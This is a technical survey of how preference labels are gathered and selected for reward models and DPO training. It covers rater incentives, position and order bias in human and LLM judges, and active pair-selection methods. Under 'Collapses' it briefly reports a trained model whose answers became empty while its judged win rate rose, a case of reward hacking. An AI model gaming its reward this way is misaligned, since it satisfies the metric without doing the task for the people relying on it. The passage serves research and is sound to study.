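Suppose a rater has ten comparisons to make, three of them golden, and reading each pair properly costs her 10 cents in effort. If she reads everything, she gets each golden question right 90% of the time and all three right 73% of the time. If she clicks at random, she gets all three right 12.5% of the time. With a $2 bonus for getting all three right, reading everything raises her expected pay by $1.21, which is more than the $1 it costs her. But if she can recognise the golden questions, she can read only those three, for 30 cents,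 and click at random on the other seven.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested such a bonus on 90 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Half answered real golden questions, and half answered "instructed" ones, which tell people which answer to give. In both groups, people who answered all their golden questions correctly were also more accurate on seven ordinary comparisons. The real golden questions were better at separating careful raters from careless ones, perhaps because they are harder to spot.

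This comparison shows that golden questions can identify careful raters, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful. The researchers counted a label as accurate when it matched the preference recorded in the dataset, so a careful rater with unusual tastes would look careless. Developers can reduce that risk by using only golden questions on which nearly everyone agrees. But in an adaptive design, most of the other comparisons may be close, so raters could easily recognise a pair with an obvious answer as a check.

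## Effects of position, order and difficulty

Even an honest, careful rater's choice may depend on which answer is on the left, how many pairs she has already judged and how similar the two answers are. Researchers who fix their questions in advance can shuffle positions and order so that these influences average out. Shuffling is harder in an adaptive procedure, because each question depends on the rater's earlier choices. Adaptive procedures also favour close comparisons, where even a small influence can change the rater's choice.

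### Position on the screen

When people compare chatbot answers, position has little effect. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back to talk to four models side by side, and shuffled the models' places on the screen. The last place held the participant's favourite 28.6% of the time and the other three places 23% to 24% each, compared with the 25% expected if position made no difference. The effect may disappear when there are only two answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time.

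Language models that stand in for people can have much larger position effects. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the models on that person's behalf. When it read the participant's own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position as best in 33.8% of trials and the model in the last position as best in 15.0%. When GPT-4o also conducted the conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

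The direction of position bias varies from judge to judge, so a developer has to measure it for each one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. But all three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* leaned towards the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of the 15 models choosing between two persuaders picked the first option 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

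These overall shares understate the effect of order on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs are so one-sided that order makes no difference, and the other half are evenly matched. If the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time overall, it must pick the first answer in 70% of the evenly matched pairs.

A more direct test is to show the judge the same pair in both orders. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, did this with four small open-weight judges on two benchmarks, and counted how often the judge changed its mind about which answer was better:

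| Judge | JudgeBench, 534 pairs | MT-Bench, 1,802 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 19% |

When the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, so these changes were not random. On the JudgeBench pairs where the judges chose the same answer in both orders, their verdict matched the benchmark's reference 60% to 69% of the time. On the other pairs, one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. A developer can therefore use swapping to identify labels to distrust, but not to determine which answer is better.

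*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. By contrast, when *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two models of clearly different quality, the same model won all ten repetitions in both orders. A judge with a modest position bias would behave this way, because the bias can reverse a verdict only when the answers are close in quality.

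Judging every pair in both orders doubles the cost. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict to predict whether swapping the order would change that verdict. Given one JudgeBench pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict wouldn't, their predictor assigned the higher risk to the pair that would change 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could then repeat only the high-risk pairs in the opposite order, although the researchers did not measure how much this would save.

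Answer order can also distort measurements of a judge's accuracy. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), the judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second. A developer who always put the preferred answer second would overestimate the judge's agreement by about three percentage points compared with the average of the two orders.

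#### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest correction adds one number, b, to the model:

P(first answer wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + b),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the answers in first and second place. If b is positive, the judge favours whatever comes first. In a conjoint study, the analyst can get the same result by treating "shown on the left" as an extra feature of the product.

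Suppose a judge prefers answer A 73% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds in A's favour are 1.0 and −0.2. These equal A's advantage plus and minus b, the effect of coming first, so the advantage is 0.4 and b is 0.6. With only the first order, a developer could not tell how much of the 1.0 was due to position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a version of the model that also allows ties.

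If developers randomise the order but leave b out of the model, the errors in A's favour balance those against it, so two equally good answers will each win half the time. But when one answer is better, its average win rate across the two orders is closer to 50% than it should be. For example, an answer with an advantage of 0.4 should win 60% of the time. With b = 2, it wins 92% of the time in first place and 17% in second. The average is 54%, which corresponds to an advantage of only 0.17.

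Randomising the order doesn't restore the lost information either. The table shows how much information one label gives about the difference in quality between two equally good answers when each is equally likely to come first. "In the model" means that the developer recorded the order and knows b.

| Position effect b | First answer wins | Information, position in the model | Information, position left out |
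|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.17 | 54% | 0.248 | 0.246 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.044 |

The effect in the second row is about the size of the difference between last and first place among the people in *PRISM-X*, and it loses almost no information. The more biased of the two simulations in that paper had an effect of about 1.8, close to the bottom row. At b = 2, a developer who randomises the order but ignores it in the analysis needs nearly six labels to learn as much as from one unbiased label. Recording the order and adding b to the model reduces this to about two and a half. Estimating b also uses some information, which Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for when choosing comparisons in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*.

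An adaptive procedure can accidentally undo the randomisation. Suppose a program keeps the best answer so far on the left and shows each new answer on the right. If all the answers are equally good and b is 0.6, the answer on the left beats each new one 65% of the time. Its chance of winning five comparisons in a row is 11%, compared with 3% without the bias. Adaptive Conjoint Analysis avoids this by choosing the pair first and then randomly assigning the products to sides.

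### Place in the sequence

People's answers also change during an interview. Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, reanalysed 21 commercial studies in which each respondent got a different random set of questions. They could therefore estimate average partworths separately for the first question, the second, and so on. In the seven studies with enough data, brand was on average 1.93 times as important as price in the first question but 0.99 times in the tenth.

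Tiredness doesn't seem to be the reason, because later answers were slightly more reliable than earlier ones, even in interviews of 20 questions. This was so even though by the end people took only about 12 seconds per choice, a third of the time they spent on the first. Johnson and Orme think that people initially use brand as a substitute for other qualities, and become better shoppers as they learn to weigh those qualities separately.

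Practice before the interview may reduce the shift. The importance of brand relative to price fell by about 25% between the first and second halves in the ten studies without another conjoint exercise beforehand, but by only 5% to 10% in the eight studies with one. These studies covered different products, so practice may not be the only explanation. Johnson and Orme could not say which half gives the right answer. The first question may be more like an impulse purchase, and later ones more like choosing a car.

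#### When order depends on the answers

Johnson and Orme could detect this shift because the content of the questions was independent of their position in the interview. In an adaptive interview, content and position are related. Suppose brand is worth 15 points to a shopper throughout, while price is worth 10 points in the first half of the interview and 20 in the second. A questionnaire that asks about both features in both halves gives an average of 15 for each. If the program asks about price first and brand later, it measures price at 10 points, making it seem less important than brand, while the reverse order gives 20 points and makes price seem more important.

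The order of the questions may depend on an early answer, possibly a careless one. Two shoppers with identical tastes, who learned at the same rate, could then seem to disagree about price. The analyst might try to correct this by letting the partworths for price change over time, but each shopper answered questions about price in only one half of the interview, so her answers can't be used to estimate the change. As the previous sections explained, an analyst can ignore the selection rule only if the response model is right, and a model with constant partworths is wrong here.

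Liechty, Fong and DeSarbo (2005), in *Dynamic models incorporating individual heterogeneity*, developed a model in which partworths can change through learning, fatigue or boredom. They showed that when partworths change, it matters for estimation that the design is counterbalanced, so that each question comes early for some people and late for others. A fully adaptive interview can't guarantee this, but it could include a few fixed questions at random points. The answers would show how much people's preferences had shifted, whatever else the program had asked them.

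#### Test items that get harder

An item's difficulty can also depend on its position in the test. *Impact of different item location in common-item test equating* used the answers of about 150,000 students, each randomly assigned to one of four versions of a skills test, and found that items could become harder near the end, possibly because candidates were tired. Practice can instead make later items easier, particularly when the kind of question is unfamiliar. *Investigation of Practice Effects on Item Types in the Graduate Record Examinations* (1982) reports three studies of practice effects, on items ranging from antonyms to logical diagrams.

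On a fixed test, every candidate meets an item at the same point, so the item's position is part of its difficulty. Dorans and Kingston (1982), in *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test*, advised test makers to keep position-sensitive item types in the same place when they put old and new versions of a test on one scale. This isn't possible on an adaptive test, where the same item may come third for one candidate and thirtieth for another.

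Suppose that each later place in a test makes an item 0.024 logits harder, which is about the rate in one 20-item test of early literacy. The test maker calibrates items in 20-item forms, then uses them in an adaptive test that stops once the standard error is low enough. Two candidates are equally able, but one finishes after 20 items and the other after 40. The second candidate's items come ten places later on average than they did in calibration, so if the trend continues, they are 0.24 logits harder than their calibrated difficulties. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the second candidate will score about 0.24 lower than the first, which is 80% of a standard error of 0.3.

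#### Early choices that shape later ones

In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010) ran three field experiments with people configuring custom-made suits or cars. Changing the order in which customers chose the features changed the suits they designed and the cars they bought, including the price, because order affected how often they accepted the option the company suggested.

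A 2008 conference paper of the same title attributes this to mental effort. Customers who start with the features that have the most options tire early and then accept more of the suggested options, even for simple features. Those who start with the simple features should show little of this effect. In this account, early decisions affect later ones by tiring people. This differs from anchoring in the strict sense, where people stay close to the first value they see.

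This matters for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint, where the shopper screens a pool of variations on a product she built herself. If the product has ten features and the program changes three on average, each level she picked will reappear in about 70% of the pool. If she was tired by the time she reached screen size and accepted whatever the program suggested, that size would appear in most of the pool, and the analyst would also count it as a deliberate choice when estimating her partworths.

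The shopper can still correct the mistake later by rejecting products with that screen. Researchers can also shuffle the order of the features between shoppers, which balances the effect in the averages, but each shopper's pool still reflects the order she got.

### Close comparisons

In theory, close questions are the most useful. Toubia and colleagues' polyhedral method uses each answer to rule out possible partworths. A question that splits them evenly leaves half, whereas a 90 to 10 split leaves 82% on average (0.9² + 0.1²). This reasoning assumes that shoppers never make mistakes. The argument from Fisher information allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people follow the same logistic curve on close questions as on easy ones.

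Some researchers have argued that people do better than this on close questions. Hauser and Toubia cite Huber and Hansen, who wrote in 1986 that respondents find difficult pairs more interesting, and Haaijer and colleagues, who suggested in 2000 that people take longer over balanced choices and therefore make fewer errors. Steven Shugan proposed in 1980 that the effort needed to compare two products is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in their value, so halving the difference quadruples the effort.

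However, the theory describes only how much effort a close choice requires, and people may decide not to make that effort. A shopper who is nearly indifferent between two products loses little by picking the wrong one, and an interview respondent who is paid a flat fee loses nothing.

Hauser and Toubia looked for this extra care in the laptop-bag study, whose partworths they had already found to be biased. Using only the paired comparisons, they estimated that response error was 16% larger for the adaptive, utility-balanced pairs than for the fixed ones, a difference significant at the 1% level. They caution that selection bias could affect the estimate, but it would probably make the adaptive group's error look too small. If the 16% refers to the standard deviation, a researcher would need about 35% more adaptive questions to compensate.

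The result does not show that close pairs confuse people, because the adaptive questions differed from the fixed ones in other ways and different people answered each set. The questions were also metric, and people may stretch the scale when answering such questions.

#### Stretching the scale

If people like to use the whole answer scale, as Green, Krieger and Agarwal suggested, close pairs can inflate the estimates. Suppose a shopper sees only pairs whose true differences are 1 or 2 points on a scale that runs to 4 in each direction. She may answer 2 and 4 to cover the scale, and the analyst will then estimate partworths twice as large as they should be. If she stretches every answer equally, the dollar values stay the same, because the partworth for price also doubles. But Adaptive Conjoint Analysis combines these answers with the ratings she gave before seeing any pairs, and the two may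 no longer be on the same scale.

Stretching could also account for some of the extra response error, because someone who multiplies all her answers by 1.16 also multiplies her errors by 1.16, without being any less sure of what she likes.

Stretching comes from how people react to the pairs, whereas the winner's curse comes from how the program picks them. A researcher could separate the two by showing one group's adaptive pairs to a second group. The second group's errors would not have influenced the choice of pairs, so the winner's curse would disappear, but any stretching would remain. Green, Krieger and Agarwal offered stretching only as a hypothesis to explain their data, and the laptop-bag study didn't include this test.

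Plain choices have no scale to stretch, and balance can make them more efficient. But Hauser and Toubia prove that, for choices between two options, the best questions are less balanced when people's answers are less accurate.

#### How much noise cancels the advantage

Raters are less consistent when two model answers are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, whereas a method that looks for informative comparisons would concentrate on the "slightly better" ones.

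The Bradley–Terry model already predicts that people will often contradict themselves when two answers are almost equally good, and the information formula takes this into account. Close pairs therefore lose their advantage only if people are less consistent on them than the model predicts.

Suppose a rater judges close pairs and clearer pairs, and the answers' features differ by the same amount in both. She is equally likely to choose either answer in a close pair, and she chooses the better answer in a clearer pair 80% of the time. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a close pair and 0.16 for a clearer pair, so a label on a close pair provides 56% more information.

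Now suppose that on a share g of the close pairs she gives up and clicks at random. If d is the difference in reward, her chance of choosing answer A is

g/2 + (1 − g)σ(d).

At d = 0, the slope of this curve is (1 − g)/4 instead of 1/4. Information is the square of the slope divided by p(1 − p), which is still 1/4, so a label on a close pair now provides

((1 − g)/4)² / (1/4) = (1 − g)²/4.

If g is 0.2, the close pair provides 0.16, the same as the clearer pair, so one random click in five close pairs is enough to cancel the advantage. If g is 0.4, the close pair provides 0.09, the same as a pair on which she chooses the better answer 90% of the time.

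An increase in noise like the one in the laptop-bag study would cause a smaller loss of information. If the standard deviation of the errors on close pairs were 16% larger, the information would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19. That is still more than the 80% pair provides, and about the same as a pair on which she chooses the better answer 75% of the time. For metric questions, however, balance has no theoretical advantage to offset any extra noise.

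Position bias in a language model used as a judge can have an effect similar to random clicking, even if the model never clicks at random. With b = 2, the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 88% of the time, and the pair provides 0.105 units of information in either order. In another pair, an unbiased judge would choose the better answer 80% of the time. When the better answer comes first, the biased judge almost always picks it, and the label provides only 0.03 units. When the better answer comes second, the judge picks it only 35% of the time, and the label provides 0.23 units. The average over the two orders is 0.13, more than the evenly matched pair provides. A program that selected comparisons without allowing for position would wrongly rank the evenly matched pair higher.

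## Choosing which language-model answers to compare

If a language model writes sixteen answers to a prompt, a rater could compare 120 pairs. Extra answers cost little to generate, but every comparison takes a rater's time, so developers pay for only a few per prompt. They can choose those pairs at random or use active preference learning, which means choosing the pairs whose labels they expect to be most informative. Researchers disagree about what makes a label informative, and some of their rules lead to nearly opposite choices.

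### Closeness and disagreement

Many rules rely on an ensemble, in which developers train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting values. The models tend to agree where the labels have settled which answer is better and to differ elsewhere. Suppose four of them each predict the first answer's reward minus the second's. In the table, the spreads are standard deviations, and a predicted choice is the probability that a rater picks the first answer.

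| Pair | Predicted differences in reward | Average | Spread of the differences | Spread of the predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in two wordings | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Two answers that contradict each other | 2, −1, 2, −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| A good answer and a nonsensical one | 7, 3, 7, 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

The simplest rule picks the pair with the smallest average difference, which here is the same answer in two wordings. Machine-learning researchers call this rule uncertainty sampling, and it applies utility balance to model answers. But because the two wordings barely differ, the label would give the reward model almost no information.

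*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) pairs answers with similar scores, as in a Swiss tournament, the method that examiners first used for portfolios. It also uses a rough estimate of how much information each label should add. With few labels, this combination did better than random pairing and every other method the paper tested.

Other rules choose the pair on which the ensemble's predictions differ most. One option that Liu and colleagues list uses the variance of the difference in reward, which would pick the good answer and the nonsensical one. But all four models score the good answer higher and differ only in how much higher. The logistic curve is almost flat at large differences, so differences of 3 and 7 both mean that the rater will almost certainly choose the good answer. A rule based on the spread of the predicted choices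 picks the two contradictory answers instead.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method of this kind, double Thompson sampling, which gave the paper's best results. The program draws a reward model at random from the ensemble and picks the answer that model scores highest. It repeats this with a second random draw, and the rater compares the two answers. Each could plausibly be the best available, so raters rarely see poor answers.

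Entropy measures how varied a language model's answers to a prompt are, and it can be used to choose prompts. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.33. With ten equally likely answers, it is 2.30. In 2024, William Muldrew and colleagues proposed using entropy to choose prompts for models trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

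However, a prompt can have varied answers even when people's preferences among them are predictable. A request for a poem has countless possible answers, but the developer may already be able to predict which poems people will like. Long answers also have low probabilities, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Unless the developer adjusts for length, the rule will favour prompts that call for long answers.

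### D-optimal design

D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs whose labels, taken together, give the information matrix with the largest determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region in which the true weights probably lie, so the aim is similar to that of the polyhedral methods, but D-optimal design also allows for noise. Subhojyoti Mukherjee and colleagues applied it to preference labels in 2024.

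Suppose a reward model has one weight for accuracy and one for politeness, and the labels so far provide 10 units of information about accuracy and 1 about politeness. In one pair, the answers differ by two units of accuracy and the rater is equally likely to choose either. By the information formula, a label for this pair adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 unit of information about accuracy. In another pair, the answers differ by one unit of politeness and the rater makes the predicted choice 80% of the time, so a label adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16 units of information about politeness.

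The first label would raise the determinant from 10 to 11 × 1 = 11, and the second would raise it to 10 × 1.16 = 11.6. The second label provides less than a sixth as much information as the first, but D-optimal design selects the second pair because the developer knows so little about politeness.

Developers who send comparisons to many raters at once can use the same criterion to choose a whole batch. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use it this way to compare sequences of actions instead of texts. They generate the candidate sequences by repeatedly drawing a plausible reward function at random and training a policy to do well under it.

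### Settling which answer is better

Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that D-optimal design can use labels to reduce uncertainty that no longer matters. If a good answer is known to beat a nonsensical one by between 3 and 7 points, a developer who only wants to know which is better doesn't need a more exact figure.

Their rule scores each pair as the margin of error of the estimated difference minus the size of that difference. If the margin of error is two standard deviations, the contradictory answers in the table score 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, the two wordings score 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, and the good and nonsensical answers score 4 − 5 = −1. A negative score means that the developer can already tell which answer is better, so the rule selects other pairs.

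In one of Zhao and Jun's examples, their rule needs far fewer labels. Each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and all but one have a clear winner. A rule that always tries to reduce the widest margin of error labels every pair about equally often, so the number of labels it needs grows as d/ε², where ε is the difference in reward between the two answers in the close pair. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the number grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

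Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also present a more elaborate algorithm whose guarantee depends on the actual pairs, so the algorithm is guaranteed to finish sooner when most of them are easy. They prove that the main term in this guarantee is close to the best any method could achieve, provided no difference in reward is too large.

The guarantee requires labels that had no influence on the choice of pairs. After choosing pairs adaptively, the algorithm sends them all for labelling a second time and fits the final reward model only to the new labels. Hauser and Toubia removed endogeneity bias from their simulations in the same way, by keeping the questions and redrawing the errors. This step roughly doubles the cost, and the simpler scoring rule omits it.

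Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human judgements about which answers are more helpful or less harmful. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a final layer and selected 50 labels at a time. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and caught up later. The simpler rule, which combines elements of both, predicted the human choices better than either.

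In a second test, the reward models chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new rule's choices above those of all five alternatives, but some of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero.

On simulated data, the rule that picked the pairs closest in reward did much worse than every other method. Forty of the 100 pairs were close, and apart from their small differences in reward, they all tested the same combination of features. The rule kept choosing these pairs and neglected the other combinations.

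### Improving the finished model

Correctly ranking two almost equally good answers doesn't help users much, because they lose little if the model gives the slightly worse one. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model that developers train with it. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose pairs for their effect on the finished model.

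They prove upper and lower limits on how far a model trained with DPO on n labels falls short of the best possible one. Given enough labels, both limits are proportional to

tr(I Σ⁻¹)/n,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I measures how much the model's own answers vary in each feature, and Σ measures how much the chosen pairs differ in each feature.

Suppose the answers have a variance of 9 in length and 1 in politeness, and every available pair differs by one unit in just one of these. If a share w of the labels goes to pairs that differ in length, the trace is 9/w + 1/(1 − w). An even split, which D-optimal design would choose if all the pairs were equally close, gives 18 + 2 = 20. The trace is smallest at w = 3/4, which gives 12 + 4 = 16. With that split, the developer needs a fifth fewer labels than with an even split to get the same result.

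The best split depends on preferences that nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues calculate the split with the starting model instead, and prove that this works well if training doesn't change the model much. They choose all the pairs in advance, so the method isn't adaptive, and errors in early labels can't affect later questions.

In simulations with sixteen answers to each of 200 prompts, the trained model's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, and 58% to 61% smaller than with ActiveDPO. However, ActiveDPO normally selects pairs as training proceeds, and here it was limited to a single batch.

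Han and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 labelled pairs in Anthropic HH. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, models trained on selected pairs had higher win rates than those trained on arbitrary ones. The researchers found a similar advantage with only 175 labels when they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews.

### Pairs with a large gap

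A labelled pair is also a training example. A rater's choice between a good answer and a nonsensical one is predictable, but the pair still gives a language model a clear example of what to write and what to avoid. In 2025, Geng and colleagues proposed the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which states that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more for training than how good the answers are.

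*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with answers from 30 open-weight models. An ensemble predicted the quality of each answer, a selection rule chose one pair per prompt, and a large language model labelled the pair. One new rule reverses double Thompson sampling by pairing the highest-scoring answer under one random draw with the lowest-scoring answer under another. A second new rule picks the pair whose quality gap could be largest, allowing for error in the predictions.

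These two rules produced better language models and reward models than random pairs, double Thompson sampling and a rule based only on uncertainty. They matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. The new rules need only one comparison per prompt, whereas pairing the best answer with the worst requires a judge to score all 30.

### Choosing who labels

Developers can choose the rater as well as the pair. Liu and colleagues describe models in which rater j prefers answer 1 with probability σ(β_j(r_1 − r_2)), where β_j is the rater's consistency and r_1 and r_2 are the answers' scores. Consistency works like the discrimination of a test item. On an evenly matched pair, a rater with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. The program can then search for the best combination of rater and pair. Many of these methods assume that a rater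 is equally consistent on every topic, but newer ones let consistency vary.

*CoAct* (2026) sends selected pairs of answers to an outside labeller and has the model being trained label other pairs itself.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

According to Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, earlier studies reported that active selection cut the number of labels by a factor of two to five. Asghari and colleagues tested their own method at Google DeepMind, and it cut the number by a factor of more than ten.

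The researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model and used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the program sent one pair of them for labelling. After each batch, the researchers updated the reward model and the language model.

To choose the pair, they attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network combined a fixed random part with a trainable part, so the networks' predictions differed until training on labels made them converge. Each network predicted the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer in every pair, and the program picked the pair whose probabilities varied most across the networks. The ensemble increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

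One prompt was to classify a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral".

The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on real human feedback. The simulator scored both answers, turned the scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model and drew the label at random with that probability. The researchers also used it to measure the results. On 1,000 prompts they had held back, they calculated the average probability that the simulator would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's. They compared four procedures:

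| Procedure | Source of the answers | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting model | two random answers |
| Periodic | a model retrained after every 25,600 labels | two random answers |
| Online | a model updated after every 64 labels | two random answers out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | a model updated after every 64 labels | the pair with the most disagreement out of sixteen |

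With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed procedure reached a win rate that the offline procedure needed more than 200,000 labels to match. Updating the models during collection accounts for most of the gap between the offline and online procedures, and choosing which pairs to label accounts for the gap between the online and information-directed procedures. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each procedure but report the tenfold reduction in labels only for both changes together.

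The Weekly Salt's newsletter review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes that plain online updating helped but did not close the gap. Choosing the pairs therefore helped in this simulation, but by less than a factor of ten.

Timing explains only part of the gain from online updating. The online procedure also trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers and added a small positive constant to each training signal. Without that constant, performance rose at first and then fell sharply.

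#### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement. They fitted the win rate w after n labels with the formula

w = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each procedure, and then extended the curves.

If b₁ is the exponent for the information-directed procedure and b₂ the one for offline training, the gain is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. If b₁ were only 1.8 times b₂, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. The offline curve would also have to keep the same form up to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

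### An experiment that favoured random pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that deliberately choosing which answers to compare had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random with the same number of labels. They trained four language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. They used DPO and kept updating each model on comparisons between its own latest answers.

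The active method first chose the prompts with the highest entropy. Among the answers to those prompts, it then chose the pairs whose implicit rewards differed most. An answer's implicit reward measures how much more likely the answer is after training than under the starting model.

The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and from three versions of GPT-5. In each setting, the model that supplied the labels also judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. The researchers separately measured changes in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table gives selected results, averaged over repeated runs.

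| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
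| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, and active selection did in the other 10. When the three versions of GPT-5 judged instruction following, random pairs gave win rates of 53% to 58%, while active selection gave 49% to 52%, which is hardly an improvement on the starting model.

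#### Collapses

A model's win rate can rise even as its answers become useless. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with Beaver as the judge, its answers averaged 206 characters at first. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%.

On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost about 10 to 12 points of accuracy with random pairs under two of the judges, and almost none with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may therefore stabilize fragile models, though they don't think this justifies the extra resources it requires.

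The evidence for this benefit is limited. With Beaver as the judge, the average change under random selection was −9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three runs. A drop of about 28 points in one run and little change in the other two would give roughly these figures. On the instruction task with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with both methods. Across all 27 combinations, random selection led to average losses of more than nine points in six cases, and active selection did so in three.

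#### The cost of selecting

Choosing the pairs and training on them took 181 seconds per cycle with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. This difference matters when a reward model can supply labels almost instantly, but it would matter much less with human raters. If a cycle covers 64 labels, active selection adds less than three seconds of computing per label, far less time than a person needs to read two answers.

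### Why the two experiments disagree

DeepMind's tenfold gain is relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues' random method was already online. A fair comparison in the DeepMind experiment uses the two procedures that update after every 64 labels, where selection gives a smaller gain.

The selection rules are also very different. DeepMind's rule selects pairs for which predictions differ across the ensemble. Oh and colleagues' rule selects pairs with the largest predicted margin, which is nearly the opposite of utility balance, and it can't distinguish a well-founded prediction from a shaky one. It also provides no basis for choosing pairs at the start of training, when the model is identical to the starting model and every margin is therefore zero.

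Later on, large margins can slow learning. In DPO, the size of the update from a pair is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave the observed choice. This is 0.5 if the model predicts a tie, but only 0.05 if it predicts a margin of 3 and the label agrees, so the pair changes the model about a tenth as much. An unexpected label would have a large effect, but such labels are rare if the predictions are good. This could explain why active selection achieved so little with the GPT-5 judges, but not the harmlessness results with DeBERTa, where the average win rates under active selection were about 97% for all three models.

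Large margins can still work well, and they gave Melikidze and colleagues their best results. But that team drew answers from 30 models, which probably differed widely in quality, and used an ensemble to predict the margins. By contrast, Oh and colleagues drew all their answers from the model being trained and used that same model to predict the margins.

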